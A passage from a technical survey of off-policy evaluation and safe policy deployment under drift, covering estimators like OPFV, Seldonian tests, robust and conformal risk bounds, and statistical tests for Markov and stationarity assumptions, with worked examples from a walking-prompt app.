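Drift sometimes repeats, as when people walk less every winter. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, use this to estimate a policy's value at a future time $t'$. The analyst chooses a time feature $\phi(t)$, such as the day of the week or the season. Their estimator, OPFV, then gives extra weight to past records that share the feature with the target time and ignores the rewards in the others:

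$$\hat V_{t'}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\frac{\mathbb 1\{\phi(t_i)=\phi(t')\}}{p(\phi(t'))}\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i,t')}{\beta(a_i\mid x_i,t_i)}\bigl(r_i-\hat f(x_i,t_i,a_i)\bigr)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i,t')\,\hat f(x_i,t',a)\right].$$

Here $x_i$ is the situation, $p(\phi(t'))$ is the share of the log with the right feature, and $\hat f$ is a fitted prediction of the reward. If a quarter of the log comes from winter, the winter records get four times their usual weight.

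Instead of stationarity, the method assumes that the chosen feature captures what will return and that $\hat f$ can predict any other change between the matching past times and the future one. Shimizu and colleagues prove that the bias equals the average error in $\hat f$'s prediction of that change. A finer feature, such as the month instead of the season, usually leaves less for $\hat f$ to predict but also leaves fewer matching records. They propose choosing the feature by estimating this trade-off from the log.

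The OPFV simulation used a one-year log to evaluate a policy in the following year. Part of the reward depended on which of eight seasons it was, and the rest changed with the exact time. With a thousand records and equal weight on the two parts, OPFV's estimates tracked the policy's value through the second year, while a forecasting method based on fitted curves had large errors in some seasons. OPFV's bias fell as its time feature divided the year into more seasons, up to the true number of eight. But when seasons determined at most 20% of the reward function, OPFV was no more accurate than methods that assume stationarity.

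They also used the approach to learn policies from a month of logs from Kuaishou, a video-sharing app, and evaluated them on the following month. The reward was the time spent watching a video divided by its length. The best version of their method averaged 1.67 over ten runs (standard deviation 0.63), and the best competitor, which ignored drift, averaged 1.48 (standard deviation 0.31). Ten runs with that much variation are too few to establish a difference, and the values are off-policy estimates, since nobody deployed the policies.

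A short log can also make a lasting change look seasonal. If people walked after 40% of prompts last summer and 20% last winter, the decline might have come from the weather or from people losing interest in the app. A one-year log can't separate the two because it contains each season only once. If people lost interest, an estimate for next summer based on last summer's records will be far too high.

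## Approximate and worst-case bounds in safety decisions

Deciding whether to deploy a policy requires a rule for turning an estimate and its interval into a decision, and the usual rule uses the interval's pessimistic end. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) describes a typical version, which picks the candidate policy with the highest lower confidence bound and keeps the current policy if no candidate's bound is above the current policy's value.

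### Tests that can return no solution

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, built a general framework around such rules. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it limits how often it returns an unacceptable result. The user supplies a measure $g$ of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when a policy is unacceptable. If $a(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm returns from data $D$, the requirement is

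$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D))\le 0\bigr)\ge 1-\delta .$$

A typical Seldonian algorithm uses one part of the data (20% in one example) to choose a candidate that seems likely to pass the safety test, and the rest to compute a high-confidence upper bound on $g$ for that candidate. If the bound does not exceed the threshold, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the user keeps the existing policy. SPIN, the smooth-trend safety test described earlier, follows the same pattern.

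The probability in a Seldonian guarantee applies to the procedure, not to any one result, as with a confidence interval's coverage. An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" also meets the guarantee, so meeting it doesn't imply that the algorithm is useful.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on simulated insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, with $g$ measuring any increase in dangerously low blood sugar. Over 200 trials, their algorithm never chose a treatment that made low blood sugar more common, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalized it.

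All of this assumes that deployment resembles the data, because the requirement compares policies in the system that produced $D$. In the walking app, the target policy is worth 0.944 walks over two hours and the behaviour policy 0.84, so with enough data the target policy would pass a test that requires an improvement. If receptive people then start to ignore prompts, the values fall to 0.56 and 0.575, and the target policy becomes slightly worse than the one it replaced. Returning "No Solution Found" and keeping the behaviour policy would not have protected users from the change, because that policy also loses nearly a third of its value.

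### Strict and approximate intervals

The bound in a safety test can be strict or approximate. Hoeffding's inequality gives a strict one. For $n$ independent values in a range of width $b$, the average is within

$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the distribution. The normal approximation instead uses the measured standard deviation $\sigma$ and gives a half-width of $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ for a 95% interval. It relies on the average being roughly normally distributed, which is usually reasonable for large samples without extreme values.

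For 100 values between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the half-widths are 0.136 and 0.039. Now suppose that the true mean falls by 0.1 after logging. The coverage calculation from earlier gives these results, with two variations for comparison:

| Values | Standard deviation | Hoeffding half-width | Coverage of the new mean | Normal half-width | Coverage of the new mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
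| 100 | 0.2 | 0.136 | 96% | 0.039 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.136 | 76% | 0.098 | 48% |
| 400 | 0.2 | 0.068 | 0.1% | 0.020 | almost 0% |

In the first row, the Hoeffding interval's half-width exceeds the shift by 0.036, while the normal interval almost always misses the new mean. This difference can change a decision. Suppose a policy must have a value of at least 0.42, and its estimate is 0.50. It passes if we use the normal interval, whose lower end is 0.461, even though its value after the shift is about 0.40. It fails if we use the Hoeffding interval, whose lower end is 0.364. To pass the Hoeffding test, the policy would need an estimate of at least 0.556, and its value would then probably stay above the threshold after a fall of 0.1.

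This protection is accidental, because the Hoeffding interval's extra width has nothing to do with how much the system might change. The interval is wide because it allows for the most spread-out distribution possible between 0 and 1, and the actual values are less spread out. The second row shows that noisier values leave less extra width, and the third shows that more data removes it. An analyst who relied on strict bounds to absorb drift would therefore lose that protection as the evidence seemed to get stronger.

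Strict bounds are also often too wide to use in OPE, because $b$ has to cover the largest possible importance weight. In the walking app, a twelve-hour day can have a weight of 281 and up to 12 walks, so a weighted total can range from 0 to about 3,378. With a thousand logged days, the Hoeffding half-width is 145 walks, for a value that cannot exceed 12. Narrowing it to one walk would take about 21 million logged days.

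The normal approximation gives a half-width of about 1.9 walks for the same thousand days if the analyst knows the true standard deviation. But an estimate from the log can be much too small, because nearly four in five logs of this size contain no day with the largest weight.

Jiang and Li write that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice and that people use normal approximations instead. In their mountain car experiment, the lower bound was the estimate minus $C$ standard errors. When most candidates were good, the results were best with $C=0$, which means no safety margin. But when they deliberately trained candidates to perform badly, a smaller $C$ led to more harmful choices. A safety margin may therefore be needed to reject bad candidates, even if it seems wasteful when most candidates are good.

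Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use approximate bounds quasi-Seldonian. They defend these algorithms as a practical compromise because medical research routinely relies on similar approximations, but they want researchers to state the assumptions clearly so that users can judge them. The stated assumptions should include independence, approximate normality, and an unchanged system. Even the strict bound requires that the system not change.

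### Evaluating a policy in the worst of many systems

To allow for drift on purpose, an analyst can define a set $\mathcal U$ of systems that might be in place at deployment and report the policy's lowest value in any of them:

$$V_{\text{worst}}(\pi)=\inf_{Q\in\mathcal U}V_Q(\pi).$$

Distributionally robust evaluation estimates a policy's worst-case value over a set of systems, usually all those within some distance, called the radius, of the system that produced the log. If the deployed system is in the set, the policy's value there is at least that worst-case value, apart from estimation error.

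Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, apply this to single decisions. They let only the relationship between the situation $X$ and the outcome $Y$ change, which they call concept drift, and keep the mix of situations fixed. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under the new distribution $Q$ of the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. For a radius $\delta$ (no longer an error probability), the robust value is

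$$V_\delta(\pi)=\mathbb E_{X}\left[\;\inf_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_{Y\mid X}\,\|\,P_{Y\mid X})\le\delta}\mathbb E_Q[\,Y(\pi(X))\mid X\,]\right].$$

It would be impossible to check every distribution in the set, but the inner minimum equals

$$\max_{\alpha\ge 0}\left\{-\alpha\log\mathbb E_P\!\left[e^{-Y(\pi(X))/\alpha}\mid X\right]-\alpha\delta\right\},$$

which requires searching over only one number for each situation. Wang and colleagues estimate this quantity from logged data and prove that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples. The result can therefore have its own confidence interval, which covers sampling error on top of the allowance for drift.

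The radius determines how pessimistic the answer is. Suppose people in a given situation walk after 60% of prompts. A radius of 0.02 allows this rate to fall to 50%, a radius of 0.08 to 40%, and a radius of 0.18 to 30%. The allowed drop grows roughly with the square root of the radius, and more data doesn't shrink it.

Allowing everything to change makes the worst-case estimate more pessimistic. Suppose half of all hours are rainy, and people walk after 90% of prompts in dry hours and 10% in rainy ones, for an average of 0.50. With a radius of 0.02, the worst case is 0.44 if only people's responses can change. It falls to 0.40 if the weather can change too, because the share of rainy hours rises to 58%. However, anyone can check whether it is raining more and reweight the estimate if it is. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that a change in situations is often visible before deployment,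 so there is no need to guard against its worst case. A change in outcomes usually isn't visible until the new policy has been running for a while.

The simulations compared a policy trained to maximize the robust value under concept drift with one trained by a method that allows joint shifts. With a radius of 0.1 and 19,500 records, the first policy had a robust value of 0.168 and the second 0.062. This comparison favours the first policy because it uses the measure that policy was trained to maximize. The policies' worst average rewards across 100 generated test sets with shifts were much closer, at 0.217 and 0.202.

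For long sequences of decisions, the worst case has to allow for change at every step, as the earlier accumulation bounds do. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) studies an MDP with a finite number of states. For each state, it allows any distribution of actions and next states within a set Wasserstein distance of the logged one, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The allowed distributions can include transitions that never occurred in the log, while a KL set centred on the logged frequencies cannot. Each state has its own distance limit, so the problem can be solved by finding the worst distribution state by state. This also lets every state have its worst distribution at once, even if no single cause could produce all those changes together. Other methods give each transition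 probability an interval, and such models are also useful for monitoring.

### The problem of choosing a radius

The main objection to worst-case evaluation is that nobody knows what radius to use. A small radius adds almost no protection, and a large one can make every policy look unacceptable. Thomas and colleagues point out that most robust methods perform poorly unless the user can specify a small set of environments that very probably contains the true one. Wang and colleagues list the choice of radius as a limitation of their method.

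One response is to use the data to set the radius of the uncertainty set. Wang, Gao and Zha prove that, with a suitable radius, the worst and best cases over their set form valid confidence bounds, even when the log is a single long trajectory. These bounds account only for sampling error, and their results for changed environments still depend on a stated amount of change.

Earlier deployments can provide a rough figure for the radius. If the walking rate after prompts fell from 60% to 50% between two past versions of the app, that change had a KL divergence of 0.02, and a radius well below this would be hard to defend. The next change could be larger, so the figure is more useful as a minimum than as a maximum.

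A third option is to increase the radius until the decision changes and report the value at which that happens, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a radius. If the company wants at least 40% of prompts to lead to a walk and the starting rate is 60%, the policy meets this requirement up to a radius of about 0.08. Few people have intuitions about KL divergence, so it helps to add that the decision holds unless prompts become more than a third less effective. Someone who knows the users can judge whether that is likely. If receptive people stopped responding to prompts entirely, their walking rate would drop from 60% to 30%, well below the requirement. Reporting the radius doesn't make such a change less likely, but it shows the people approving the policy how much drift their decision can tolerate.

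### Risk limits when the policy itself changes

Designers can predict some of the difference between a log and a deployment because they know how the new policy chooses its actions. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this knowledge to decide how far a new policy may depart from one already known to be safe. Conformal methods use held-out data to set a threshold, with guarantees that do not require the data's distribution to have a particular form.

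Let $\pi_0$ be the safe policy and $\pi_1$ an optimized but untested one. Prinster and colleagues combine them into

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\bigl(\pi_1(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\bigr).$$

If $\pi_0$ prompts half of the time and $\pi_1$ prompts 80% of the time, $\beta=0.4$ gives the safe policy $\pi_0$. With $\beta=1$ the combined policy prompts 71% of the time, and with $\beta=1.6$ it equals $\pi_1$. The procedure starts from a small $\beta$ and increases it, each time reweighting the safe policy's data to estimate the combined policy's risk. It counts the next, unseen outcome as the worst possible, so 99 equally weighted records with five violations give an adjusted risk of 6 out of 100. The search stops before this figure exceeds the user's tolerance $\alpha$.

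Choosing the boldest policy that looks safe normally favours policies whose risk the data understate. The theorem accounts for this selection. If losses lie between 0 and $B$, the expected loss is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ would vary if one calibration record were replaced. With $\alpha=0.1$, $B=1$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, the limit is 0.118. The theorem requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute after many rounds, so the experiments used approximations.

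In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic version of a molecular design problem. Without the method, over 80% of its proposals eventually violated the design constraints. The method kept the violation rate under control, and moderate limits slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

The test problem in that experiment never changed, and the theory also assumes a stable environment. Prinster and colleagues say that if the environment is stationary, past and future data differ only in the policy. They add that their guarantees depend on a stable distribution of situations, and that users may have to recalibrate or accept extra risk if it shifts. The method therefore corrects for a change in how often the app sends prompts, but not for outside drift, such as a new phone update, or active drift, such as fatigue from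 frequent prompts.

A guarantee on average risk also allows an unlucky calibration set to produce a policy with high risk. If half of all calibration sets led to a policy with a risk of 2% and half to one with a risk of 18%, the average would be 10%, but a company that calibrates only once could get the 18% policy. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, instead limit the probability that the chosen policy's risk exceeds $\alpha$. A bound that holds with high probability for each candidate separately isn't enough for this, because the selection could pick a candidate whose bound failed.

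They therefore estimate the largest amount by which the data might understate the risk of any candidate. They multiply each record's contribution to the error by a random normal number, add up the results for each candidate, and take the largest sum. They repeat this many times and use a high quantile of these largest sums as the safety margin for all candidates. The system keeps the safe policy if every candidate's estimated risk plus this margin exceeds $\alpha$.

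| Method | What it limits | When the guarantee holds | Shift caused by a new policy | Outside drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prinster and colleagues | Average risk | Any amount of data, with exact weights | Covered | Not covered |
| Guo and colleagues | Probability of exceeding the risk limit | In the limit of many rounds | Covered | Not covered |
| Learn-then-Test, an earlier method | Probability of exceeding the risk limit | Any amount of data, if independent and from one distribution | Not covered | Not covered |

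Learn-then-Test, which gives a strict bound, kept the risk below its limit on a medical question-answering task with no shift. However, it discarded many more true statements than the method of Guo and colleagues, whose guarantee is only approximate at any finite sample size. Their method also assumes that situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so its weights, like ordinary importance weights, can't correct for a change in that distribution.

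### A calibrated limit outside its range

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a limit behaves when conditions change for simulated robots. The robots' controllers generate several candidate actions by adding random noise to a proposed one, and a scoring function picks the best candidate. Sometimes all the candidates are unsafe. Without further checks, 8.6% of chosen actions exceeded a contact-force limit or broke another safety rule.

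Singh and colleagues added a small neural network that predicts violations, and the robot acts only if the predicted risk is below a threshold. They set the threshold on calibration data, aiming for violations in at most 5% of executed actions. Their rule actually limits the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe, whereas their theorem is about the share of executed actions that are unsafe. When the robot acts on 78% of decisions, a 5% limit on the former allows 6.4% for the latter. The experiments measured the latter directly, over many random splits of the data:

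| Test conditions | Median violation rate among executed actions | Splits within the 5% limit | Decisions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
| Different temperature setting | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
| Different objects | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
| Different set of tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
| Action noise of 0.25, outside the calibrated range | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

Singh and colleagues say that the limit survived four shifts, but their results show three, plus the test without a shift. Their claim is also about the median result. Even under the calibration conditions, one split in seven exceeded 5%, and in ten simulated deployments the violation rate ranged from 1.2% to 7.1%. An average guarantee permits this kind of variation.

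The calibration data included noise levels from 0.02 to 0.20. The median violation rate was 4.4% at 0.20, 5.4% at 0.21, and 11.2% at 0.30, so it exceeded the limit almost as soon as the noise left the calibrated range. At 0.25, the check also allowed the robot to execute more decisions than before, even though conditions were more dangerous. Engineers set this noise level themselves and could have stopped the robot when the noise left the range. A worn gripper or a slippery floor might have a similar effect, but no setting would reveal it.

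Singh and colleagues recommend calibrating over a slightly wider range than the robot will need, which works for variables someone has thought to vary. But when they trained the predictor on seven tasks and tested it on three others, the median violation rates were 5.2%, 5.7% and 9.4%, all above the target. Every experiment took place in simulation, so the results are weak evidence of how large such failures would be on a real robot.

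### What to state beside a bound

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If it relies on a bound from old data, it must argue separately that the data still apply. *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this step explicit for shops' inventory policies. A language model writes candidate policies, and the system approves one only if a confidence interval shows that it outperforms a reference policy in a replay of past demand. The paper defines the gain in replay and the gain in deployment separately, and names "replay transfer" between them as a condition for auditors to check.

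A safety case should give at least the following information beside any bound:

- The population, software version and dates of the data, and the period for which the decision is supposed to hold.
- Whether the bound is strict, approximate or valid only on average, along with the amount of data, the effective sample size and the largest possible importance weight.
- Which parts of the system the analysis allows to change, by how much, and where that figure comes from. If the answer is "none", the safety case should say so.
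- The smallest change that would reverse the decision, in terms that people who know the system can judge.
- The range of every setting and condition covered by the calibration data, and what the system does outside it.
- The fallback policy, with evidence that it still works.
- Who checks for drift after deployment, using which measurements, and what result would withdraw the approval.

For the policy with an estimate of 0.50 and a required value of 0.42, the central statement could be: "From 100 records collected between March and May, a normal approximation gives a lower bound of 0.461 on the policy's value. This bound assumes no change since May. The policy would still meet the requirement if its value had fallen by up to 0.041, but in last year's deployment the value fell by 0.1 over the summer." The bound alone would support approval, but a careful reviewer who also saw the size of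 last year's drop would ask for newer data first.

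## Statistical tests of the model on logged data

A reviewer with newer data still has to decide whether it comes from the same system as the old data. Several statistical tests can help using only stored data, so an analyst can run them before approving a policy or at a periodic review. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, such as "nothing changed over time", and computes a p-value, the probability of data at least as unusual as the actual log if that hypothesis were true. The test rejects the hypothesis when the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%. A test's size is how often it rejects a true hypothesis, and its power is how often it rejects a false one.

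### Testing whether the present is enough

*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) presents a test of the Markov property. The null hypothesis is that, as in a fully observed MDP, the future depends on the past only through the present observation and action.

The walking app violates the property because it doesn't record mood. Suppose its log contains only prompts and walks. Among people who didn't walk last hour and get a prompt now, 46% walk if they got no prompt last hour, but only 35% if they did. The earlier prompt may have made them weary, and ignoring it suggests that they may have been weary already. A past action therefore helps predict the outcome, which it could not do in an MDP.

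Counting is enough when there are only two actions and two outcomes. With continuous measurements such as blood glucose, hardly any two histories match, so Shi and colleagues compare prediction errors instead. A forward model predicts a later observation from the observation and action just before it. A backward model "predicts" an earlier observation and action from the ones just after. If the Markov property holds, the two models' errors are uncorrelated:

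$$\mathbb E\Big[\big\{g(O_{t+q})-\mathbb E[g(O_{t+q})\mid O_{t+q-1},A_{t+q-1}]\big\}\big\{h(O_t,A_t)-\mathbb E[h(O_t,A_t)\mid O_{t+1},A_{t+1}]\big\}\Big]=0$$

for every gap $q\ge 2$ and all functions $g$ and $h$. The equation still holds if one of the two predictions is wrong. The bias from imperfect models therefore depends on the product of their errors, which is much smaller than either error alone. The backward half of this protection requires a behaviour policy that acts only on the current observation.

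For $g$ and $h$, Shi and colleagues use sine and cosine waves with random frequencies, because the averages of all such waves determine a distribution. They fit the models on some trajectories and compute the errors on the others. They then average the products of errors for 100 random pairs of frequencies at each of nine gaps, and the test statistic is the largest of these averages in absolute value, scaled for sample size. The largest of so many noisy averages will be well above zero even in a true MDP, so they simulate normal random numbers with the same covariances and reject only if the statistic is larger than the simulated maximum would usually be.

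Shi notes that the test can't detect every violation. In some non-Markov systems, the average product is zero for all choices of $q$, $g$ and $h$, so the test would not reject even with unlimited data.

### Choosing how much history to keep

If the test rejects, the analyst can add the previous hour to the state and test again, then add another hour, and so on. The analyst then uses the shortest history that the test doesn't reject as the look-back length. If the test keeps rejecting even with a long history, a hidden state is a more likely explanation, because no fixed amount of history can fully replace one.

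Shi and colleagues tried the test on simulated diabetes patients whose blood glucose depended on the last four hours. With 10 to 20 patients and eight weeks of hourly data, the false-alarm rate was close to nominal in almost all cases, and power rose with the number of patients. They also simulated the tiger problem, a toy POMDP, with 50 to 200 trajectories of 20 steps. At the 10% level, the test rejected well over half of the time in almost all settings, though less often when the state included more history. When they added the tiger's true location to the observations, the false-alarm rate was about nominal.

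The real data came from six people with type 1 diabetes, followed for eight weeks. The observations were average glucose, carbohydrates and exercise in each hour, and the action was the insulin dose. The first four p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so at the 1% level the procedure chose four hours of history. Shi's survey gives slightly different values for the same test and compares them with a newer test by Zhou and colleagues, which uses generative models for the predictions:

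| Hours of history | p-value, 2020 test | p-value, newer test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.240 |
| 5 to 9 | between 0.066 and 0.092 | between 0.243 and 0.485 |
| 10 | 0.103 | 0.338 |

Both tests select four hours at the 5% level. At the 1% level, the newer test would stop at three hours or less, while at the 10% level the 2020 test would reject every length up to nine hours. The choice of four hours therefore depends on using the conventional 5% threshold. Shi considers the newer test's p-values more reliable because the 2020 test rejected true hypotheses too often in some simulations.

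Policies learned with four hours of history also had the highest estimated value, −52.57, compared with −90.82 for one hour and −54.85 for eight. These figures are off-policy estimates, each based on three patients' data at a time. The evidence strongly supports using more than one hour of history but only weakly supports choosing exactly four.

The app example shows why a hidden state can look like a short memory. The table compares groups of people who all get a prompt now and whose earlier prompts differ in only one hour. Everyone got a prompt in every hour since then, and nobody walked in any of the hours compared. The last column gives the number of records needed in each group to detect the difference 80% of the time at the 5% level.

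| Hour that differs | Walking rate now if that hour was silent | Walking rate now if it had a prompt | Records needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour ago | 46.3% | 35.0% | about 290 |
| Two hours ago | 35.9% | 33.8% | about 8,200 |
| Three hours ago | 34.0% | 33.7% | about 360,000 |

An analyst with a thousand such records would probably find the effect of the last hour, miss the rest and conclude that the app has a two-hour memory. That model would predict quite well here, because moods change quickly. If moods lasted for days, the omitted history could matter much more.

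A p-value also doesn't measure how serious a violation is. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a score between 0 and 1 that is meant to do so. A random forest first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. The score is the share of the remaining error that a simple regression can remove by using older observations. Mysore tested it by adding increasingly persistent sensor noise to six simulated control tasks. The score rose with the persistence of the noise in 7 of 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm, but fell in 8. The failures occurred mostly in tasks with few observed variables, because the forest had already learned the noise pattern and the regression could not reduce the error further. A low score is therefore not good evidence that a model is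 adequate. The score also has no known false-alarm rate.

### Comparing value functions before and after each date

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, test whether a system has changed over time. They compare estimates of the optimal Q-function, $Q(a,s)$, which is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. For each candidate date $u$ between the start of the log, $T_0$, and its end, $T$, they fit one function to the data before $u$ and another to the data after it. One version of their test statistic is

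$$\max_u\;\sqrt{\frac{(u-T_0)(T-u)}{(T-T_0)^2}}\;\cdot\;\operatorname{average}\,\bigl|\hat Q_{\text{before }u}(a,s)-\hat Q_{\text{after }u}(a,s)\bigr|,$$

where the average is over the logged situations and actions. The square root is 0.5 for a date in the middle of the log and 0.3 for a date with only a tenth of the log on one side, so comparisons based on little data count for less. In their simulations, they exclude dates even closer to either end.

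The largest gap over all dates is positive even when nothing has changed. To estimate how large noise alone would make it, Li and colleagues simulate it 2,000 times by multiplying the fitted functions' residuals by random normal numbers. The p-value is the share of simulated values that exceed the observed one.

One method finds the most recent usable data by testing a short stretch at the end of the log for a change. If the test detects no change, the method extends the stretch further back and tests again. It stops the first time a test detects a change and keeps the longest stretch that passed.

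In the main simulations, each person had 100 time points and the system changed at the midpoint. The tests kept false alarms near 5% with either 25 or 100 people. Power rose with the number of people and the amount of data from before the change, and gradual changes were harder to detect than sudden ones. A policy learned from the selected stretch of data earned much more reward than one learned from the whole log, and about as much as one learned using the true change date.

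In a second simulation, modeled on a study of medical interns, the system changed at time 25 of 50. The test gave too many false alarms when the tested stretch began at the change, because people's states had not yet settled into their new pattern. A stretch that began five steps later had the correct false-alarm rate. The estimated change time was therefore usually 30, which discards some good data but excludes data from the old system.

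The test can miss changes that matter for OPE. In the final version of their paper (2025), Li and colleagues distinguish several kinds of stationarity. If the transition and reward functions are stationary, then the Q-function of every stationary policy is too, including the optimal Q-function, but the reverse need not hold. Suppose people walk with probability 0.6 after a prompt at home or no prompt at the office, and with probability 0.3 otherwise. The app doesn't affect where they are next hour. If the share of hours they spend at home falls from 80% to 20%, the optimal Q-function stays the same, because the best action always gives a 0.6 probability of walking. But the value of always prompting falls from 0.54 to 0.36. Anyone evaluating a fixed policy should therefore also compare how often each situation occurs before and after the date. *A Robust Test for the Stationarity Assumption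 in Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, Shi and Wu, 2023) proposes a test based on a model of the system, which is closer to what OPE requires.

### The study of medical interns

Li and colleagues applied their test to the 2018 Intern Health Study, in which an app sent activity messages to doctors in their first year of training. Each week for 26 weeks, the study randomly assigned each intern to receive activity messages with probability 1/4. The state was sleep, mood, and step counts from the current and previous weeks, and the reward was the average daily step count. The researchers tested three specialties separately because work schedules differ and a change may not reach everyone at the same time.

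They searched for changes in the first 22 weeks and learned policies from the selected data. They then estimated the policies' values, in steps a day, using the last four weeks:

| Specialty | Interns | Recent weeks kept | Policy from those weeks | Policy from all 22 weeks | Policy used in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 141 | 6 | 8,237 | 8,108 | 7,824 |
| Pediatrics | 211 | 5 | 7,883 | 7,925 | 7,731 |
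| Family practice | 125 | 22 (no change found) | 8,063 | 8,063 | 7,968 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, dropping old data raised the daily step count by 129 in emergency medicine but lowered it by 42 in pediatrics. With a discount factor of 0.95, the gain was 168 steps and the loss was 112.

Li and colleagues explain the loss in pediatrics by the pattern of p-values, which fell and then rose as the tested stretch got longer. This pattern suggests that the system changed at least twice and returned to something like its earlier behaviour after the second change. The old data were then relevant again, so discarding them only made the estimates noisier. A rejection shows that some of the data differ, but an analyst should check whether older periods resemble the present before deleting their data.

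The evidence of a benefit is also weak. Only one of the three specialties gained from the procedure. The values are off-policy estimates from four weeks of data, and Li and colleagues give no standard errors for them. A further change during those four weeks would affect the comparison too.

### Splitting a log into regimes

If old conditions can return, an analyst may prefer to sort old data by regime instead of discarding it. *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2020) does this for single decisions, such as which article to show a visitor. The paper assumes that a hidden regime determines the mix of situations and the rewards, that it stays constant between sudden changes, and that the policy's actions don't affect it. The method splits the log by estimated regime and uses importance weighting to learn a policy for each. After deployment, another algorithm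 switches among these policies according to the rewards they earn.

One way to split the log is to compare the average reward in the $w$ records before each point with the average in the $w$ records after it. The method marks the point with the largest difference, excludes its neighbourhood, and repeats until no difference exceeds a threshold. Hong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this puts at most $Sw$ records in the wrong regime, where $S$ is the number of segments. The proof requires segments longer than $4w$ and a window of at least

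$$w\ge\frac{8\ln(8T/\delta)}{\Delta^2},$$

where $T$ is the number of records and $\Delta$ is the smallest change in the behaviour policy's value. With 100,000 records, $\delta=0.05$ and a change of 0.08, which is about what the walking app's behaviour policy loses if prompts stop working, the window must contain about 21,000 records. The segments would have to be longer than 80,000 records, so the guarantee would not cover even a single change in the middle of the log. The detector may still work in practice with less data than this.

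The detector also monitors only the behaviour policy's average reward, so it can miss a change whose effects cancel in that average. Suppose people used to walk after 60% of prompts and 30% of silent hours, and these rates swap. A behaviour policy that prompts half of the time has an average reward of 0.45 before and after the swap, but the average for a target policy that prompts 80% of the time drops from 0.54 to 0.36. Applying the detector to rewards weighted for the target policy would reveal this change, but the weights add noise, so the detector would need longer windows.

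The other way to split the log is to fit a hidden Markov model, which estimates each regime's rewards and how likely the system is to move from one regime to another. It can give the same label to similar periods far apart in time. Hong and colleagues have no error bound for this version, but it performed better in their experiments. In a simulation with five regimes that changed every 10,000 rounds, it earned 0.621 per round, compared with 0.601 for the change-point version and at most 0.550 for a single policy.

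They also built a simulator from six days of clicks on Yahoo news articles, with click rates that varied over time. On the following four days, the hidden Markov version had a relative click rate of 1.24, the change-point version 1.21 and the best single policy 1.17. Both regime methods could keep adapting during this test while the single policies could not, so the gain doesn't come only from splitting the log.

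Splitting the log by regime gives one value for the policy in each regime. The policy's future value also depends on how often each regime will occur, which the analyst has to forecast. Hong and colleagues tune the number of regimes, because too few mix different systems together and too many leave little data for each.

### Hidden state or drift?

Rejecting the Markov property doesn't prove that there is a hidden state, because drift can produce the same test result. Suppose everyone stays receptive, so mood has no effect, but halfway through the log the walking rate after prompts drops from 60% to 30%. In the combined log, people walk after 50% of prompts if they walked after the previous one, and after 41% if they ignored it. Past responses help predict the next one only because they are evidence of which half of the log a record comes from. A model with a hidden mood could fit this pattern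 well, but it would wrongly predict that people will become responsive again.

The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. People tire over the day, so a stationarity test that compares morning with afternoon but leaves out mood may well find a change.

Running both tests may not show whether the cause is a hidden variable such as mood or a real change in the system, because either can make both tests reject. The Markov test's null hypothesis includes transition probabilities that stay fixed over time, and the stationarity test requires a state with the Markov property.

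Comparing whole days can help if moods reset overnight. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) presents a way to test whether the distribution of responses, given the situation and treatment, is the same at all times. The method can treat an entire episode as a single time step, with the sequence of actions as the treatment and the sequence of rewards as the response. In the two-hour version of the app, people who get two prompts walk in 1.00 of the two hours on average. That average already includes the effect of weariness within the day, so it should stay the same from week to week. If prompts stop working, the average falls to 0.55. The comparison is harder for longer days, since a twelve-hour day has 4,096 possible sequences of prompts.

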